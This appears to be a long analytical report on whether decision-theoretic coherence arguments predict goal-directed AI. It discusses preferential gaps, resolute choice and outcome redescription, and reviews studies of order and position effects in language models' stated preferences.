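An agent with preferential gaps can be resolute without acting against its preferences. Under Thornley's policy of never choosing something worse than an option it turned down, an agent that swapped the egg for the album refuses to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. It has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so its earlier choice settles only what its preferences leave open. This fits a proposal Gustafsson describes, on which an agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. Gustafsson says it is hard to see what would be irrational about departing. That may be right, but Thornley needs only an agent that doesn't depart, whether or not departing would be irrational.

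The policy does violate Hammond's second premise. If the tree began with a choice between the album and the cheaper egg, the agent might take either. It refuses the cheaper egg only because of what it turned down earlier.

Thornley later extended the policy to cover gains as well as losses, and he calls the extended version the Caprice Rule. It represents the agent by several utility functions, and forbids any series of trades if another available series is at least as good according to all of these functions and better according to at least one. The agent chooses arbitrarily among the remaining series. Suppose the agent holds A, and can swap it for B and then swap B for A+, which is A with a bonus. The agent will finish with B or A+, but not with A.

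Sami Petersen has formalized this idea. At each node, a plan is permissible if it passes two tests. First, no plan now available may be better than it, or better than a plan equal to it. Second, no other plan that passes the first test may have been better than it at an earlier node. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never ends up with a plan that it could have improved on by its own preferences, given what it knew. The result holds for naive agents under certain conditions on the probabilities, and for sophisticated agents more generally. It holds almost by definition for resolute agents.

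Petersen also asks whether such an agent gradually loses its gaps, since each option it turns down restricts its later choices. He shows that this effect has a limit. Suppose the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two options in the same group but none from different groups. It can then still choose arbitrarily between the best options of each group, no matter how many unforeseen choices it faces. For example, an agent with gaps between eggs and albums will always be free to choose between the best egg and the best album.

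These proofs assume that the agent has the same preferences between plans at every node. This holds for an agent with a preferential gap, but not for one whose preference reverses after a question.

### Whether such an agent would close its gaps

Alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with preferential gaps would choose to get rid of them. They treat the agent as a committee of two people who share a pizza and can each veto any trade. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Together they have no preference between mushroom and anchovy, or between anchovy and pepperoni, but they both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

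Suppose that half the time John and David have a mushroom pizza and can trade it for anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and can trade it for pepperoni. John vetoes the first trade and David vetoes the second, so they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. If they had signed a contract giving up both vetoes, they would eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. With the utilities that Wentworth and Lorell assign, David's average would rise from 2 to 2.5 and John's from 1.5 to 2. If one trade comes up more often than the other, they can give up the veto on the more frequent trade only some of the time, so that they still eat the same amount of anchovy. Under either contract, the committee ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so its preferences are now complete.

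Thornley replied that this works only against a committee that looks at one trade at a time. An agent using the Caprice Rule compares whole series of trades, so it already makes the profitable ones and gains nothing from a contract. An agent too short-sighted to see the series never learns what it has missed, so nothing prompts it to change. Wentworth answered that an agent that thinks ahead may still not know which offers will arrive. Thornley extended the rule to cover this case by treating an uncertain future offer as a lottery.

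By this stage the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. A planner that compares whole policies in the pizza example will reject "refuse both trades", because both utility functions rank "accept both" higher. The Caprice Rule produces the contract's behaviour without a contract. We can still distinguish an agent that follows the rule from one with complete preferences, though one reader concluded otherwise. An agent with a gap between A+ and B may choose either, and may still choose A+ if we add B+ to the menu, whereas an agent that was indifferent between A+ and B would always take B+.

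The strongest part of Wentworth and Lorell's argument concerns designers and training processes, which can look ahead for an agent that doesn't. The result still depends on which offers are common. If the agent is equally likely to miss a bonus by choosing A as by choosing B, a fixed preference between them leaves its chance of missing one at 50%. Thornley concedes, though, that an agent with gaps has no obvious reason to preserve them, since turning a gap into a preference never makes it do something it now considers worse.

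### Resolute agents with order-dependent preferences

None of these writers applies the rules to agents whose strict preferences change with the questions they have considered. The analysis below is new to this report.

Take the agent that values tea and coffee at 5 each and adds 1 to whichever it considered last. Suppose it holds tea, has just considered coffee, and ranks all its plans once, by its present preferences. The best plan is to pay 0.5 for coffee and refuse every later swap. An agent that sticks to its plan never pays to undo its own choices. When the trader describes tea, the agent keeps its coffee, even though swapping back would now gain it 0.5. With the drinks machine, it pays after considering coffee but not after considering tea.

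But from the moment the agent adopts the plan, all its choices fit a single utility function, which assigns 6 to coffee and 5 to tea. Its ranking at that moment satisfied the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so a plan chosen by that ranking maximizes expected utility, and the agent carries out the plan whatever questions follow. The order of the questions that came before the plan therefore determined only which utility function the agent maximizes afterward.

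Resolute choice is more useful to an agent with the Allais preferences. Its ranking of lotteries violates independence even at a single moment, and keeping to a plan preserves the violation. The agent pays one penny to move the switch to the 90% gamble, leaves it there, and never pays the second penny. An observer who later sees it take the certain million in a fresh choice can tell that it isn't maximizing expected utility. Resoluteness thus preserves departures from expected utility within a single ranking but removes those that consist of changes in the ranking over time.

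A plan also covers only the offers that the agent foresees. To handle unforeseen offers consistently with the plan, the agent has to remember the ranking that produced it, which amounts to remembering a utility function. If the agent uses its present preferences instead, the order effect returns with each unforeseen offer, and a trader who makes such offers can exploit the agent again.

The agent's ranking of plans could itself depend on the order in which it considers them. Suppose it considers "end with tea" and then "end with coffee", and adds 1 to the value of whichever drink it considered last. It adopts the coffee plan, but would have adopted the tea plan if it had considered them in the reverse order. Neither plan is dominated, because both rankings favour having more money and neither plan wastes any. Whoever sets the initial order can decide which drink the agent pursues, but can't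 then make it switch back and forth between them.

That safety depends on whether the agent adds the extra 1 to the drink or to the plan it considered last. Suppose it adds the 1 to the plan and compares "keep the tea", worth 5, with "swap twice at 0.3 each and end with tea", worth 4.4. If it considers the second plan last, that plan's value rises to 5.4, so the agent adopts a dominated plan and carries it out resolutely. To prevent this, it must discard dominated plans before it ranks the rest.

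### Compromise between rankings

Letting the first ranking decide everything is arbitrary, since the agent could just as easily have considered tea last. The agent could instead treat its rankings as Thornley treats several utility functions, and refuse to end up with anything that every ranking places below an option it turned down. After paying 0.5 for coffee, it would refuse to pay another 0.5 for tea, because it would then have the tea it started with but 1 less to spend, which both rankings place below where it began.

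This stops the pump, and the agent still has no single ranking. But unlike Thornley's agent, this one has to act against a strict preference. When it refuses the second swap, it prefers tea by 0.5, even after the price of the swap. It would refuse even a free swap back, giving up 1 by its current preferences, because it can't recover the 0.5 it has already spent and would end up worse off than when it began. Gustafsson's complaint about past costs had little force against an agent that was only breaking a tie, but it applies in full here.

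Wentworth and Lorell's argument is also stronger in this setting. Suppose the agent will receive tea on one day and coffee on the next, and each time will have just considered the other drink. Without planning ahead, it will pay 0.5 to swap on both days and still have one of each. Under both rankings, the two days are worth 11 if it refuses both swaps and 10 if it accepts them, so an agent that can plan ahead should refuse under either ranking.

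The same reasoning extends to any set of choices the agent can foresee. If the agent can randomize between plans, a standard geometric argument shows that every plan that can't be improved by one ranking without a loss by the other maximizes some weighted average of the two utility functions. With equal weights, tea and coffee are both worth 5.5, so the agent never pays to swap them and leaves the drinks machine alone. This is the fixed rate of exchange that Easwaran and Stern's view of group coherence suggested. The agent can still let order decide between drinks when the choice costs nothing, but that is just breaking a tie, which expected utility permits. (The result requires the rankings to agree about probabilities. If they don't, the compromise need not correspond to one set of probabilities and one utility function.)

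### Which escapes concede the prediction

The sophisticated agent keeps its order dependence permanently. It is also the agent most vulnerable to an opponent who understands it, because it will pay for silence and pay twice at the drinks machine. A defender of the coherence argument can therefore still say that the agent has something to gain by changing, and the pressure to change is greatest where its opinions are about outside facts.

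An agent that resolutely follows a single ranking avoids those drawbacks and behaves as the coherence argument predicts, provided that the ranking satisfies the axioms. The same is true of an agent that follows a compromise covering every foreseeable trade. In both cases the argument correctly predicts the form of the agent's later behaviour, but the order of early questions, or the weights in the compromise, determines its goals. An observer who knew only that the agent avoided dominated strategies could not predict whether it would end up pursuing tea or coffee.

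The lasting departures that involve no sure loss come from preferential gaps and resolute choice rather than order dependence. An agent with real preferential gaps can keep them under Thornley's or Petersen's rule, and a resolute agent can keep a ranking that violates independence. Both agents would be counterexamples to the coherence argument even if they considered everything in the same order. Order dependence itself causes a lasting departure only when the agent doesn't commit to one ranking or to a compromise, perhaps because it can't foresee its choices, can't remember its earlier rankings, or loses too little to make planning worthwhile.

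## Counting the order as part of the outcome

A simpler way to reconcile order-dependent agents with the theorems is to count the order in which they consider their options as part of the outcome. This doesn't require them to plan ahead or change anything they do. If "tea, considered first" and "tea, considered last" are different outcomes, an agent can switch between tea and coffee while keeping a single ranking of outcomes.

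The agent values tea and coffee at 5 each and adds 1 to whichever it considered last. In the table, it has four outcomes instead of two.

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Tea, considered last | 6 |
| Coffee, considered last | 6 |
| Tea, considered first | 5 |
| Coffee, considered first | 5 |

When the agent considers coffee last, it chooses between "coffee, considered last", with utility 6, and "tea, considered first", with utility 5, so it takes coffee. When it considers tea last, it takes tea for the same reason. If it also ranks lotteries over the four outcomes by expected utility, it satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

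This also changes the explanation of the money pump. After the first swap, the agent holds "coffee, considered last". When the trader then describes tea, this becomes "coffee, considered first", which is worth 1 less, so the agent pays to swap back. The agent's preferences are consistent, but the trader keeps lowering the value of what it has bought. As before, the agent would have done better to refuse both trades.

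### What the agent has to care about

The table implies that if tea were the only drink available, the agent would pay up to 1 to consider it last, but the agent's choices between drinks don't support this. Suppose we subtract 10 from the two outcomes that can occur when the agent considers tea last, so that "tea, considered last" is worth −4 and "coffee, considered first" is worth −5. The agent still picks the same drink in each order, but according to the new table it would pay up to 9 to consider tea first.

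In *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, the philosopher John Broome (1993) warns economists about a mistake of this kind, which is to treat something that causes your preferences as something they are about. Suppose getting older makes you care more about comfort and less about excitement. We can represent your preferences at age t by the function (t/100) × log(comfort) + (1 − t/100) × log(excitement). If your life contains more comfort than excitement, the function's value rises with age, but that doesn't mean you like getting older, because other functions represent the same preferences at every age and can fall as you get older.

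Order may also affect the agent's choice without being something the agent cares about. We can test this as we did with the candidates' files, by guaranteeing the agent tea and seeing whether it will pay to choose when it considers the tea. If it pays, the redescription is accurate. If it won't pay in either direction, and the same is true of coffee, the agent violates transitivity even with four outcomes. It prefers "tea, considered last" to "coffee, considered first", which it likes exactly as much as "coffee, considered last". But it prefers "coffee, considered last" to "tea, considered first", which it likes exactly as much as "tea, considered last".

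### Every behaviour maximizes something

A defender could divide the outcomes again, according to whether the agent was choosing a drink or an order. With enough divisions, we can make any pattern of choices consistent. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) shows how to do this for cycles. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, we split A into two outcomes, "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". This removes the cycle, because the agent now ranks "A when the alternative is B" first, followed by B, C and "A when the alternative is C".

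Filipović applies this to an investor called Herb, who wants only the highest return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. His preferences are transitive when we distinguish four outcomes, although they seem cyclical.

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah used the most extreme version of this recipe against the coherence argument. His reasoning has five steps.

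1. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't limit what an outcome can include, so an outcome can be a complete history of what the agent has observed and done.
2. A policy specifies an action for every possible history. For any policy, we can write a utility function that gives the agent 1 whenever it takes the action the policy specifies, and 0 whenever it takes another action.
3. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, and no other policy does as well. Every policy therefore maximizes some utility function.
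4. Some policies aren't goal-directed. Shah's examples include a robot that does nothing but twitch.
5. So knowing that an agent maximizes some utility function doesn't tell us that it is goal-directed.

(If some actions can end the process early, an agent might depart from the policy to collect more points. To prevent this, the function must give 0 at every step after a departure.)

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that rates its actual history above all others. This includes the agent that pays to swap drinks forever. Its history includes every drink the trader described, so we can write a function that rewards each swap, and by that function's standard the agent loses nothing. But we can't use the function to predict what the agent will do, because we have to know what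 it will do before we can write the function.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) reports a similar worry about people. If the descriptions of outcomes can include everything that matters to someone, expected utility theory becomes "effectively vacuous" as a standard of rationality.

Shah also imagines a world without chance, in which an AI can predict everything perfectly. The axioms about lotteries would hardly matter there, and an AI would satisfy the others just by having a transitive ranking of outcomes. Advanced AI should be about as dangerous in that world as in ours, yet a transitive ranking alone is no reason to think that a machine is dangerous, because the danger depends on which outcomes it ranks highly.

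Shah thinks people will probably build goal-directed AI systems, but that the case for this depends on facts about people and training. One reply is that grading an AI on its results during training will remove any preference for going round in circles. That is plausible, but this and Grace's claim that there is pressure towards goal-directedness are both claims about training, and neither follows from the theorem.

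### When order makes a real difference

Broome had already tried to stop this kind of redescription in his book *Weighing Goods* (1991). His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Cities bore Maurice and mountains frighten him, but he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. His preferences are transitive if staying at home counts as two outcomes, one cowardly and one not.

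To allow only reasonable redescriptions, Broome proposes that we treat two outcomes as different if and only if something about them would justify preferring one to the other. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) distinguishes this rule from another version, in which the outcomes remain separate but the agent must be indifferent between them when nothing justifies a preference. Under either version, unless the order of the drinks justifies a preference, tea must have the same utility in both orders, and so must coffee, so the agent can't prefer tea in one order and coffee in the other.

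Order can pass Broome's test if it has changed something that matters. Suppose Ann asks an agent to help her move house on Saturday, and it promises to. Ben then asks for help on the same day, and the agent turns him down. If Ben had asked first, the agent would have promised to help him and turned Ann down. Its choice depends on the order of the requests, but helping Ben instead would break its promise to Ann, which is a good reason to rank that outcome lower. The description of the outcome should mention the promise, not just the order. If the agent had promised nothing, Ann's asking first would give it much less reason to favour her.

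Suppose a restaurant shuffles the dishes on its menu every evening. A diner who knows this chooses the soup when the soup is listed first and the salad when the salad is. A dish's position gives the diner no information, and each dish tastes and costs the same wherever it appears. By Broome's test, "soup from the top of the menu" and "soup from the bottom" are the same outcome, so the diner's preferences between soup and salad really conflict.

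Many cases fall between these two. If considering a dish last makes it more enjoyable, the extra enjoyment belongs in the description of the outcome. So would a change in meaning if "bank teller" meant different things in different contexts. Filipović gives a harder case. If Maurice stayed home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having refused to visit some. If feeling silly justifies a separate outcome, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat shares when he could have bought Volkswagen doesn't. To apply the test, we must already know which preferences are rational.

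Other philosophers have looked for a rule that relies less on outside judgment. James Dreier requires people to have suitable preferences about choices they could never face. For example, Maurice must prefer staying at home to mountaineering when we imagine that staying at home would not be cowardly. Filipović objects that Herb could easily have the corresponding preferences about shares. Mamou thinks decision theory should assume that a description already includes everything relevant to the agent, and leave the question of whether the description is legitimate to a separate theory. But Herb would say that the alternative on offer is very relevant to him. Filipović suggests giving up redescription and accepting that transitivity is not always required. The coherence argument would then lack one of its axioms in some cases.

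Broome's test creates another difficulty for the coherence argument. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he describes a moderate Humean as someone who believes that no preference is irrational by itself, but that some combinations are. The coherence argument is based on the same position. It depends only on whether an agent does badly by its own standards, so that the argument can apply to an AI with any goal. Broome's test uses an outside standard, by which some goals are mistakes. An AI that wanted soup from the top of the menu, and would pay to get it, would fail the test without losing anything by its own standards.

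### Valuing only the final state

Another way to limit redescription is to specify in advance what the agent values, as Wentworth and Lorell do in *A simple toy coherence theorem*. Their agent moves through a series of states, and each action completely determines the next state. The agent values only its final state. Wentworth and Lorell prove that some policies can't be optimal for any such values, except in the trivial case where all final states are equally good.

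Their example is an agent that could move to any state at any step but always stays where it is. If it starts in A, it never moves to B, so A must be at least as good as B, and by the same reasoning B must be at least as good as A, since the agent also stays in B if it starts there. This is true of every pair of states, so they must all be equally good.

More generally, suppose that at some step the agent picks A over B from one starting point and B over A from another. If its policy is optimal, the final state it reaches from A must be exactly as good as the one it reaches from B. If reversals like this link all the final states, they must all have the same value. Wentworth and Lorell show that the policies with this property are exactly the ones their theorem excludes. The proof doesn't involve traders, bets or money pumps.

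The argument depends on the agent placing no value on the steps before the final outcome. If we could attach rewards to those steps, we could make any policy optimal, as Shah did. Wentworth's companion article, *Coherence of caches and agents*, also considers only long-term utility for this reason.

The agent in the theorem has no memory apart from its current state, so order can affect its choices only if the state records the order. Suppose the earlier states record which drink the agent considered last, but the final state records only its drink and its money. After considering coffee, the agent gives up tea and 10 units of money for coffee and 9.5. After considering tea, it gives up coffee and 10 for tea and 9.5. If more money is always better, these choices can't be optimal:

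V(tea, 10) > V(tea, 9.5) ≥ V(coffee, 10) > V(coffee, 9.5) ≥ V(tea, 10)

Here V is the value of a final state, and the chain would make tea and 10 units of money better than itself.

Some order dependence is still possible. The agent can use order to break ties between equally good final states, and an earlier event can change which final states it can reach. Wentworth and Lorell add that their result extends to nearly optimal agents, which may reverse their choices between options of nearly equal value. Order could decide such an agent's choice only when the options are close in value. The theorem applies only to settings without uncertainty, so it doesn't cover agents that learn something from the order.

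If the final state also includes which drink the agent considered last, the agent's choices can be optimal again, with the utilities in the first table. Someone therefore still has to decide how much detail a final state includes. Leaving out the past also excludes the agent that keeps its promise to Ann, because that agent cares about how it reached the final state, unless the state contains some trace of the promise. Shah points out more generally that utility functions over snapshots of the world can't capture everything people care about.

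A reader of *A simple toy coherence theorem* raised a more basic objection by asking why we should expect a superintelligent AI to care about such final states. The theorem doesn't give a reason. It assumes that the AI cares mainly about distant results, which is close to assuming that the AI is goal-directed.

### Coarse or fine outcomes

The coherence argument therefore faces a dilemma. If outcomes are coarse, like "tea" and "coffee", learning that an agent maximizes expected utility is informative, because many possible agents don't. But agents whose strict preferences reverse with the order are among those that don't, so the representation theorems don't apply to them. If outcomes are fine enough to include the agent's whole history, the theorems apply to these agents too. But they also apply to the twitching robot, so they give us no reason to expect an agent to pursue goals, gather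 resources or resist shutdown.

One approach between these extremes, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to choose the description that best balances simplicity against fit with the agent's preferences. The first table does well by this standard because it needs only four utilities. If it is accurate, the agent is goal-directed in an unusual way, since it will try to get a drink and also try to consider that drink last. But if the effects of order are irregular, the description quickly becomes useless. An agent with ten options can consider them in 3,628,800 orders. Giving each option a separate utility in each order takes over 36 million numbers, ten times as many entries as it takes to list what the agent picks in each order.

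Broome's test doesn't make the theorems apply to the troublesome agents either. Order passes the test in cases like the promise, where something else has changed that explains the agent's choice. In cases like the shuffled menu, the agent still has conflicting preferences because order fails the test. To predict that a capable AI won't be like the diner, a defender of the coherence argument needs evidence about what such systems come to care about, which the axioms don't provide.

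## Whether AI systems show order effects and whether training removes them

Most of the evidence comes from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models are trained first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. An experimenter can ask a model the same question many times with no memory of earlier attempts carrying over, so order effects are easier to test in models than in people.

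Most studies swap two options within a single question. This can reveal position bias, a tendency to pick whatever comes first or last, but not whether an earlier question changes what a model prefers. Testing that requires asking the earlier question and then offering the same choice in the same layout. An effect of earlier questions would be a more serious problem for the coherence argument than position bias.

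### How often position decides the answer

Developers often use one model to judge other models' work. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tests four such judges on 1,200 pairs of summaries each, with every pair shown in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, they often picked the same position both times and so reversed their verdict. This happened for 24% of pairs with GPT-OSS-120b and 53% with DeepSeek-V3.1. A judge that chose at random would do the same for about half the pairs, so a high rate can come from noise as well as from position bias.

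Repeating a question without changing the order helps separate order effects from noise. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports this test for JEV, a model it compares with language models on political science tasks. When 493 requests were repeated exactly, JEV chose the same winner in 98.6% of cases. When the order changed, it switched winners in about 9% of pairs, so most of the switching wasn't noise. In one task, JEV favoured the second option. In another, it had almost no overall bias towards either position, yet nearly as many pairs flipped, so being first apparently helped some options and hurt others. A fixed bias towards one position wouldn't do that, although nearly tied pairs could flip for trivial reasons.

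Older models varied widely in how much the order of options affected their choices. In the 27 runs that *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines, the model's choice depended on position for between 8% and 84% of the items, with a median of 40%. GPT-3.5 chose the second of two film summaries about nine times in ten, while Llama 3.1 70B chose the first of two product texts 92% of the time. The bias could also change between runs of the same film test on the same day, with GPT-3.5 choosing the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the next. *SCOPE* (2025) found that ChatGPT and Llama models tended to pick the first of four answers, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the last.

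These opposite biases can cancel out when researchers combine answers from different models. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models 2,182 cultural dilemmas with ten options each and found negligible position bias in the combined answers, which doesn't rule out a strong bias in some of the models. Even in the combined data, 15.5% of the selections of Eastern European options occurred when they were listed first and 6.4% when they were listed eighth. Without position bias, both figures would be about 10%.

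Order effects get stronger as lists get longer. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models answered questions with up to 160 options. As the lists grew, the models' choices shifted towards the top, although the correct answers were spread evenly. Reversing the numbering made little difference, so the shift was caused by an option's place in the list, not its number. An agent that stops at the first good-enough option would produce the same pattern.

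### What a flipped answer means

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of whether language models have utility functions. They asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times per order, and averaged the answers.

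They then looked for utilities that would explain the averages. Their method gives each outcome x a utility that varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the means differ by one unit and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

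Larger models fit this description better. Their preferences formed cycles in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples, and they valued lotteries at close to their expected utility. When they answered open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest utility over 60% of the time.

Order effects became rarer as models grew but did not disappear. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the remaining ones as the models' way of expressing indifference when forced to choose. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when offered $10,000, and the car in both orders when offered $1,000. When its choice depended on the order, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". The fitted utilities also predicted new choices better when the researchers averaged over both orders.

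This evidence doesn't establish indifference, because $1,000 to $10,000 is a wide range. If GPT-4o were indifferent between the car and $3,000, one extra dollar should make it take the money in both orders. If it still answered "A" in both orders at $2,500 and at $4,000, it would have either a preferential gap, like the one between the egg and the album, or a bonus for the first position worth more than $750. The better predictions don't settle the matter, since averaging turns any pure position effect into a 50–50 answer, whatever its cause.

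Critics of the study suggested treating an option's position as part of the outcome and estimating what a model would give up to get the position it prefers, much as the table of four outcomes did for tea and coffee. One critic also reworded the question and found that GPT-4o's preferences between people of different nationalities became much weaker. Averaging over both orders does not correct for the effect of wording.

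Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, examine how strongly an option's position affects a model's choice. They asked 12 models to choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk, and required each answer to be a single token, the unit in which models produce text. A model gives every possible token a score. When it picks one of two options at the standard setting, it picks the one whose score is higher by d with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). If a model's scores are available, researchers can therefore see how strong a preference is even when the choice never changes.

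Buchanan and Foster found that the models' rankings of investments were almost perfectly transitive and that the models rejected investments that were worse in every respect. But changing an option's position could change the value a model gave it. Adding a third option that was plainly worse could also change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two over the other. These shifts affected the choice only when the options were close in value.

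Suppose that listing an option first adds 0.5 to its score. If X otherwise scores 3 more than Y, the model picks X 97% of the time when X is first and 92% when it is second. If X otherwise scores only 0.2 more, the figures are 67% and 43%, so the option it usually picks depends on the order. This model has a nearly stable ranking plus a small bonus for position. The bonus can cause losses, but in any single choice the loss is never more than the bonus is worth.

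How close the options are in value helps explain why some recent AI judges have high flip rates while other studies find orderly preferences. The judges often compare options that are about equally good, such as two summaries of the same text, while the other studies include options that differ more in value, such as a pet parrot and a change in the law. The flip rates come from different tasks, so they can't show whether position bias has changed over time. The best evidence that larger models have less position bias is the comparison by Mazeika and colleagues, who gave all their models the same questions.

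### One ranking or several

*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) found only a few violations of transitivity when ten Llama models chose between gambles. The violations occurred only in versions further trained for chat or to follow instructions, not in the base models, which had only learned to predict text. Further training therefore doesn't automatically make preferences more coherent.

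*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven newer models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. One ranking for each model and subject predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting, and the models passed the transitivity checks. But the study reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that Zhou and Ackerman similarly found no reliable effect when they tried to use models' preferences to improve their performance. Consistent answers about outcomes are therefore weak evidence that a model will work towards the outcomes it ranks highly.

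Money gives a stricter test, because every answer has to fit the same scale. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asked models to judge flights, apartments and hotel rooms for a person whose wishes they knew, and found that no single set of dollar values could explain the answers. Some of the failures could come from the test's assumption that a dollar is worth the same whatever else the person has.

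Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, challenge the idea that models have one ranking plus some noise. They tested seven models with publicly downloadable weights on four sets of 50 items, covering all 1,225 pairs in each set. Depending on the set, they asked the models to choose the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person a runaway car should hit. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings.

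If a model has one ranking and independent noise, its choices should obey strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. In nearly every case, Chawla and colleagues found violations too large for noise to explain, and significant violations remained when they held the order and wording fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

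Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several consistent rankings and that each answer comes from one of them, chosen at random. They estimate how many rankings it takes to describe each model's choices, giving less weight to rarely used ones. For the car dilemmas, the estimate was about 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, 2.6 for human respondents, 1.9 for Gemma 3 12B, and 1 for the newer and larger Gemma 4 31B. For jokes, it was 1 for Gemma 3 and 3.1 for Gemma 4, so more capable models don't always have fewer rankings.

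These rankings may not be values. It took nearly five rankings to describe OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations, though only one ranking is correct. A model that judged cities sometimes by fame and sometimes by region would give answers like these, so the several rankings could be different kinds of mistakes.

Either way, this instability differs from order dependence. If the model uses a hidden ranking chosen at random, the order of the options doesn't determine which ranking it uses. The instability would also be order dependence if an earlier question made the model more likely to use one of the rankings for its next answer. Chawla and colleagues can't show whether this happens, because their comparisons are separate.

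These studies look for the preference cycles that would make a money pump possible, but none of them trades with a model until it loses money. A model that would complete such a cycle across separate questions might stop if it could see all its trades.

### Whether earlier questions change later answers

*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* tested Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion parameters, on 18 pairs of questions, many of them from old opinion polls. The researchers asked both questions in a pair in one conversation, and tested each pair in both orders. They recorded the probability of each possible answer to the first question, wrote that answer into the conversation, and then measured the probabilities of the answers to the second.

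Earlier questions often had large effects on later answers. For one pair, the model always answered "no" to both questions in one order but had a 39% chance of answering "yes" to both in the other. Thirteen pairs violated the QQ equality and five satisfied it.

The results give little evidence about why the answers changed. In 17 of the 18 pairs, the model gave most of its answers with near certainty, so it behaved like one respondent with firm opinions rather than a varied population. Many changes also depended on which answer was labeled "A" and which "B". Swapping the labels changed the result of the QQ equality test for 4 of the 13 pairs in which the researchers tried the swap. Incompatible questions are an unlikely explanation for a belief that changes when someone relabels the answers.

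Mazeika and colleagues tested nearly the opposite case by inserting long records of software repairs into the conversation before asking GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for their preferences. The models' rankings barely changed. This is encouraging for stability, but software repairs have no obvious bearing on whether a model would rather save a child or receive money, and people don't usually change their preferences after answering a question about an unrelated subject either.

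A test of the serious case would use a choice like the one between the well-paid job and the quiet one. The experimenter would ask a model about repairing a roof or spending an evening, without giving it new information, and then offer it both jobs in both positions, with several sets of labels. If the model would pay for a different job after each question, position bias couldn't explain the change. Existing studies haven't tested current models this way, so they can't show whether this kind of order dependence shrinks as models improve.

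### Consistency where there is a right answer

The evidence about the newest models is better for questions with right and wrong answers. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 groups of four. The questions in a group test the same skill but differ in details such as names, layout or the order of clauses. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

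The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 86% on a stricter measure, which estimates how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 98% on a single try and 92% on the stricter measure. The weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored 69% and 19%.

GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. If the errors had been scattered at random, it would have got all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

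Newer models were more consistent than their predecessors. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74% on the stricter measure, against 50% for Claude Fable 5.1. More reasoning before answering also helped, raising Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 35% to 68%. But the test measures correctness, not preference, and most of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The results support a narrow prediction, that models become less sensitive to irrelevant details when those details make them give wrong answers. This prediction doesn't cover choices with no correct answer, such as tea or coffee.

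### Goldstein's case that language models can't be coherent

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that no amount of training will turn a language model into an expected utility maximizer. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, then picks the most likely word or draws one at random according to the probabilities. Goldstein argues that choosing the most likely description of an action is a different task from choosing the action with the highest expected utility.

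Suppose a model must choose between two of the actions A, B and C, and its probabilities reflect uncertainty about which ranking it should express.

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

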